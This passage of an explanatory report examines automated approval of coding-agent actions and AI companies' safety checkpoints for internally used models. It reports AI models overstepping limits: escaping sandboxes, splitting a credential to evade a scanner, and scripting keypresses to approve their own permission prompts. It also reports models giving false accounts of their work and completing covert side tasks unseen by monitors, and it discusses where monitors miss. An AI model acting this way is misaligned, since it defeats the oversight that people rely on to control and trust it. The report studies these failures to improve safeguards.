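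This design makes the classifier well suited to judging whether the user authorised a risky action, but poorly suited to judging whether the work is right. If the new tables lack a field for opted-out customers, the mistake is in project files that the classifier doesn't review. Auto mode can therefore replace most permission prompts, but not the review of the plan or the pull request.

Claude Code's plan review fits this division, since the engineer can approve a plan and have the agent continue in auto mode. But auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the engineer should settle those questions in the plan or explicitly tell the agent to ask.

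### Error rates in a long run

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocks an ordinary action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

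Over 1,000 ordinary actions, the two stages together would cause about four needless refusals. Most of these wouldn't interrupt the engineer, because the agent can usually find another route. The first stage alone would cause about 85, so the session would reach its limit of twenty refusals after about 235 actions, and the engineer would be answering prompts again. With both stages, needless refusals alone would reach the limit only after about 5,000 actions.

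The second stage gets this improvement by letting a larger share of dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is nine of the 52 overeager actions, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 220 cases to narrow the margin to five percentage points either way. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

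In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took a user's request that the agent "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic couldn't fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions without losing more performance elsewhere. The person who gave the original instruction has an advantage because she knows what she meant.

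Even an accurate classifier will mostly raise false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 ordinary ones, so only one block in six would be correct. An engineer who reviewed every block could soon get used to overruling the classifier, which is a good reason to let the agent try another route before involving an engineer.

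Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. The paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that few people review that carefully.

### Did auto mode reduce harm in real sessions?

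The strongest evidence from ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm was less common under auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). The difference held at every level of severity.

Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions in each mode that its safety systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would have been more common under auto mode overall. That could happen if auto mode sessions were longer, since a longer session contains more actions that might trigger a flag. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That figure doesn't measure the length of whole sessions, but it makes it plausible that auto mode sessions are longer.

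Using a model to grade harm may also have favoured auto mode, where the classifier had already removed the actions it flagged as dangerous. If the grader and the classifier missed similar kinds of harm, the grader would tend to miss what the classifier had let through. Manual sessions had no such filter, so the grader would detect more of the harm in them.

The grader also scored how explicitly the user had asked for each action. In a manual session, a user might read an approval prompt to delete old rows and approve it because they want the rows gone, even though they never typed the request. If the grader didn't count that click as a request, some of the 6.3% was harm the user had knowingly accepted.

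Finally, users chose their own mode. People working on production systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Or experienced users may have switched to auto mode and given clearer instructions. A fairer test would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions. Until then, the comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode isn't obviously more dangerous than manual approval, but weak evidence that it cuts serious harm by more than half.

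### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an equivalent for Codex, which works freely inside a sandbox but has to request approval to go beyond the sandbox's limits on files and network access. Turning on Auto-review sends most of these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user, but doesn't change those limits.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times for the same work.

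An approval rate of 99% would look like rubber-stamping in a human reviewer, so the tests with dangerous actions matter more. The automated reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by injected instructions in three categories of attack, and 90.2% when the researchers added categories such as destructive deletion. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

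Auto-review's 90.3% isn't directly comparable with the 83% of overeager actions that Claude Code's classifier caught, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. In ordinary work, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, but if some of those users approved requests without reading them, agreement with them doesn't prove that the approvals were right.

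The two companies give their reviewers different inputs. OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads more text that might mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues say their testers found cases where Auto-review could be misled, and that OpenAI was working on fixes. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

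Codex stops the agent's current turn after Auto-review refuses three times in a row, or ten times in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for one retry. Auto-review checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. OpenAI advises teams that get too many requests to adjust the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

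OpenAI has been slower to make automated approval the default. In September 2026, its Chinese help page, *权限* ("Permissions"), still recommended asking the user for approval for most tasks. Desktop app users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it.

### Automated review at a milestone

Software has also begun to review finished changes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a change for problems such as security flaws and poor performance. Another agent removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are. The system approves clean code and blocks a merge if it finds a serious fault. Cloudflare, where the median wait for a first review was often several hours, has used the system on tens of thousands of changes.

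OpenAI automatically reviews every pull request too. It chose a reviewer that finds somewhat fewer faults but raises fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Such a reviewer can save a colleague time, but a review that finds no faults is weak evidence that the code is sound. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests* presents the automated review as an additional signal before a person approves the merge. For the database move, the reviewer might find a query that fails on empty records, but it could hardly account for a preference that the engineer never wrote down.

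### Objections to automated approval

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell these agents, though Anthropic did bring in outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks, though Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

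Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with injected instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so nearly all of their resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a bigger difference, reducing the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since that test.

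A checker built on the same family of models as the agent may make the same mistakes. If the agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy, a classifier with the same misunderstanding would allow the deletion. Removing the agent's explanations helps, because the classifier can't adopt them, but it doesn't remove habits that both models learned in training. A human reviewer isn't fully independent either, since the paid testers did worse on the commands that the check missed. Withholding the production password from the agent is a better second barrier because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

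Developers may also understand their code less well. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests the next morning. He hadn't watched the work, so he had to learn about it from the result. Permission prompts probably teach developers little when they approve nearly all of them, so developers may lose little understanding if they spend the saved time reviewing. Suppose auto mode spares an engineer 300 prompts of five seconds each. That saves 25 minutes, enough for a ten-minute plan review and a 15-minute pull request review. If she uses the time to start another agent instead, she will understand less than before.

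Responsibility is harder to settle. When a person approves a deletion, the record shows who could have refused. When a classifier approves it, the user may never have seen the command, and the company that built the classifier doesn't promise safety. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". When he works on production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself. Holding the user responsible is sensible when he chose the mode, but less fair to an employee whose company chose it for her. The employer should name who sets the rules and who answers for unattended work, and keep a log of what the classifier approved.

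The Gusto engineer's practice matches Anthropic's advice on high-stakes production changes. Other customers in Vorwerck's article apply similar limits to messages to other people. The Nuro engineer personally checks reviews that the agent writes for colleagues, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve e-mails or Slack messages.

### Dividing up the database move

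The engineer could divide the decisions like this.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a query in the project | Agent | She can undo it and will see it in the pull request |
| Run a command on the test database | Automated check | There are many, and most are harmless |
| Use a password found in a file | Automated check refuses | She never authorised it |
| Accept the plan | Engineer | It depends on wishes that she may not have written down |
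| Merge the code | Colleague, after tests and an AI review | Software finds some bugs but may not know what the team wanted |
| Tell another team about the change | Engineer | The message goes out in her name |
| Run the production migration | Engineer and a second reviewer | Nobody can fully undo it |

Before handing over another kind of decision, the team could run the automated check without acting on its verdicts, while people continue to decide. The team could then measure how often the check and the human reviewers each miss planted faults and reject sound changes. Agreement between the two isn't enough, because both could be approving the same faults.

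## How do AI companies use checkpoints when agents help build their models?

AI companies use agents to write training code, run experiments and analyse results for their next models. Those agents' pull requests can go through the same reviews as any other code. But the new model will soon work as an agent inside the company, so the companies also review the model itself. These reviews centre on four milestones.

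One milestone is the start of a large training run. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The model already runs commands at this stage, so it can do damage before it has any users. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model tried to get around the network restrictions of its training environment in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the access to download data that made its task easier.

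A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which the company wants stronger safeguards. The company can't schedule it because it learns from tests that a model has reached the threshold. First internal use is when employees start using the model for their own work, often with access to company code, and public release is the last milestone.

Some models are never released. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* reported that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than its best released one. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier, internal versions, so a review just before release would have come too late for those incidents.

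### What each company requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and one for automated research. Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if AI made two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automation. For example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

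Anthropic's main review document is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the decision to proceed depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those competitors already create.

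Much of this amounts to a non-blocking checkpoint. Risk Reports follow their own schedule and don't accompany each new model. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the policy doesn't require it to withdraw the model during that time. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't list them.

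The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter on paper. It committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy promises a delay only for models past the research threshold, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. The promise based on a clear lead lapses once Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. Holden Karnofsky's personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, so the old promise was less binding than it looked. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't commit it to pausing at any particular point.

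OpenAI takes its thresholds from its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, while at Google DeepMind, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Either company may have changed these arrangements since. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws, covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

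A company can apply new controls before it is certain that a model has reached a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities and extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Reviewers at these milestones increasingly examine an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, an idea from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that such cases can inform decisions about internal use. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" at each threshold because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future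 models. Arguments are easier to adapt to new models but harder for reviewers to reject, because a weak step in a well-written case is harder to spot than a missing control.

### One day of tests before internal use

Anthropic added a blocking checkpoint before internal use of Mythos Preview. Previously, employees could use a new model, including in coding tools with auto mode, as soon as a saved state had passed the tests run during training. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group.

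Staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

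The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. It also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps it claimed to have completed. But Anthropic acknowledges that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The checks hadn't tested the model hard enough in long runs, a small group couldn't reproduce the variety of real work, and the deadline led the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

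A one-day test could miss a behaviour simply because it is rare. If a behaviour appears in a share p of the model's responses, the chance that n responses contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers therefore need about 3/p responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, assuming they recognise it. In later monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses, so the testers would have needed at least 30,000 realistic responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in less than 0.0002%, which would have required at least 1.5 million.

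In one of the rare cases, an earlier version of the model tried to start a second agent with permission prompts turned off, but was blocked. It then started one with the normal prompts and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve them. The log of such a session could contain a prompt and an approval that no person had seen, so approvals should come through a channel the agent can't operate.

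Anthropic still considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it with better rehearsal and longer tasks. A one-day test can stop a model with an obvious fault, but for rarer faults the company has to widen access gradually and be able to withdraw it.

### Four stops at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped work on its models at least four times in 2026. Only the cancelled release came from a planned milestone review.

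| What stopped | Trigger | What OpenAI examined | What allowed work to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a long-running model (reported in July) | The model got out of its sandbox and hid a credential from a scanner | A new monitor, on replays of earlier failures | OpenAI judged the remaining misses low-severity and restored limited access |
| RL training of models meant for release, and the largest planned run (August) | A break-in at another company, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Research environments, monitoring and smaller training runs | Two weeks of security work; the largest run started later |
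| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models (September) | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | A flaw in the network settings, and its safeguards | Confidence that it had fixed the problem |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal tests | Honesty and respect for authorisation | Nothing; OpenAI cancelled the release |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong with the long-running model. In one evaluation, it was told to post results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on takes submissions as GitHub pull requests. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then opened a pull request. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. In another task, a scanner blocked an access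 token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it while the program ran.

A reviewer who saw those steps one by one might have approved each of them. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the work as a whole and can pause a session until the user reviews it. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before.

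That is good evidence about familiar failures but weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to incidents like these. The severity ratings also look too low. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, and only a timeout stopped the command. However, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

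The August stop followed an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused research-cluster workloads that could run code or reach the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run until smaller ones had provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had met its condition for restarting, because "more evidence" isn't measurable.

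OpenAI also introduced a deadline for responding to alerts. When the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the 20 September incident, an alert came 15 minutes after a model in training had reached the chatbot, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If the deadline applied to this run, staff should have stopped it within 30 minutes of the alert. The harness could instead stop the run automatically after 30 minutes, which would cause more needless stops but wouldn't depend on anyone being free to decide.

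OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume training only when confident that it had fixed the problem, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The stop was still in force at the end of September.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that in internal tests, the model gave false accounts of its own actions more often than its predecessor, started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave up less readily on difficult tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it also led the long-running model to search for a hole in its sandbox.

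The decision worked much like a rejected pull request, since OpenAI intends to study the causes and use the same base model for further training and later models in the series. It announced the cancellation at an inconvenient time, a day before its annual developer conference, so the review was clearly more than a formality. But Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described an "extremely high bar" specifically for models that it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. She said that development inside the company has to be safe too, but her wording suggests that a model could fail the release review and still be acceptable for internal work, where agents help build other models.

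### When thousands of agents do the research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. It also reported that about 30,000 agents run at once on one of its platforms.

People can't review that many agents one by one. If each agent reached four milestones a day and each review took 15 minutes, as in the earlier example with twelve agents, the reviews would take 30,000 hours a day, or the full working day of 3,750 people. Many of these agents probably do short jobs that don't need their own review. Even so, people can examine only a small part of the work, and software has to choose most of what they see.

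Anthropic's policy sets a goal, which it calls "eyes on everything," of keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for problems. OpenAI similarly uses classifiers to pass suspicious activity to automated investigators before it reaches staff. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. That increase is reasonable for a safeguard that covers every run, but this kind of monitoring makes the human checkpoint depend on what the software flags.

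AI systems may also produce much of the evidence that people use to decide whether an AI system is safe, which makes the process circular. Under Anthropic's policy, developers past the research threshold should therefore consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that such manipulation is plausible. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. In rare cases it also worked around broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found that the model did this to finish the user's task and saw no sign of an independent goal.

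An expert who reviews the finished research can catch problems that logs and tests don't show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished AI research. The agents did the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

The study suggests that an agent can handle the engineering and still not produce research that an expert accepts. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents' research fails, and the researchers may have favoured their own approach. A company that checked only whether the code ran and the experiments finished might have accepted both results.

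These reviewers also had an advantage most won't have, because they had already studied the same question. When agents work on a new question, perhaps nobody knows what a good answer looks like. Rejecting the work at the end also can't recover the computing time it used, so the research plan needs its own review.

### Can a company review its own models?

The people who approve a new model work for a company that wants to sell it and is racing its competitors. Anthropic openly takes the race into account in its policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but every company in the race could use it to justify going ahead.

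Time pressure has also affected the reviews themselves. Anthropic had one of its models comment on the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. The model described the assessment as assembled under time pressure, and Anthropic broadly agreed, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Claude also reviewed the August 2026 Risk Report. It criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said more time would have allowed a fuller treatment of some of them, and published the report anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the Risk Report's contents a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

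However, internal reviews have sometimes changed the result. OpenAI cancelled a release, and its new security requirements added significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after a dispute among senior staff. These examples show that a company can refuse its own model, but not how often companies have failed to stop a model they should have stopped. Companies usually announce when they stop a model, but have nothing to report when a review approves one too easily.

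Outside evaluators could make such failures easier to see. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since a trial in 2025. Anthropic reported that in the trial, METR and an internal team both agreed with the overall level of risk but questioned some of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February 2026 Risk Report. For that review, METR had access to five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

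Preparing to show work to an outsider can expose mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, which had occurred in January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. An embedded evaluator could follow a training run as it happens instead of depending on the company's later report.

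Access doesn't let an evaluator stop anything, however. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for the review. The reviewers receive the report around the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move their review earlier. Before a release, outside testers contribute to the launch decision but can't veto it.

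Embedded evaluators would become a blocking checkpoint if a company agreed not to begin a large training run or first use a model internally until they approved it. The company would have to accept delays, including some for false alarms, and trust outsiders with its most valuable secrets. The evaluators' independence would also need protection. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and discourage the use of organisations that get all their income from AI companies. A company that won't grant a veto could still let the evaluators give their verdict before its executives decide, and allow them to publish it if the executives overrule them.
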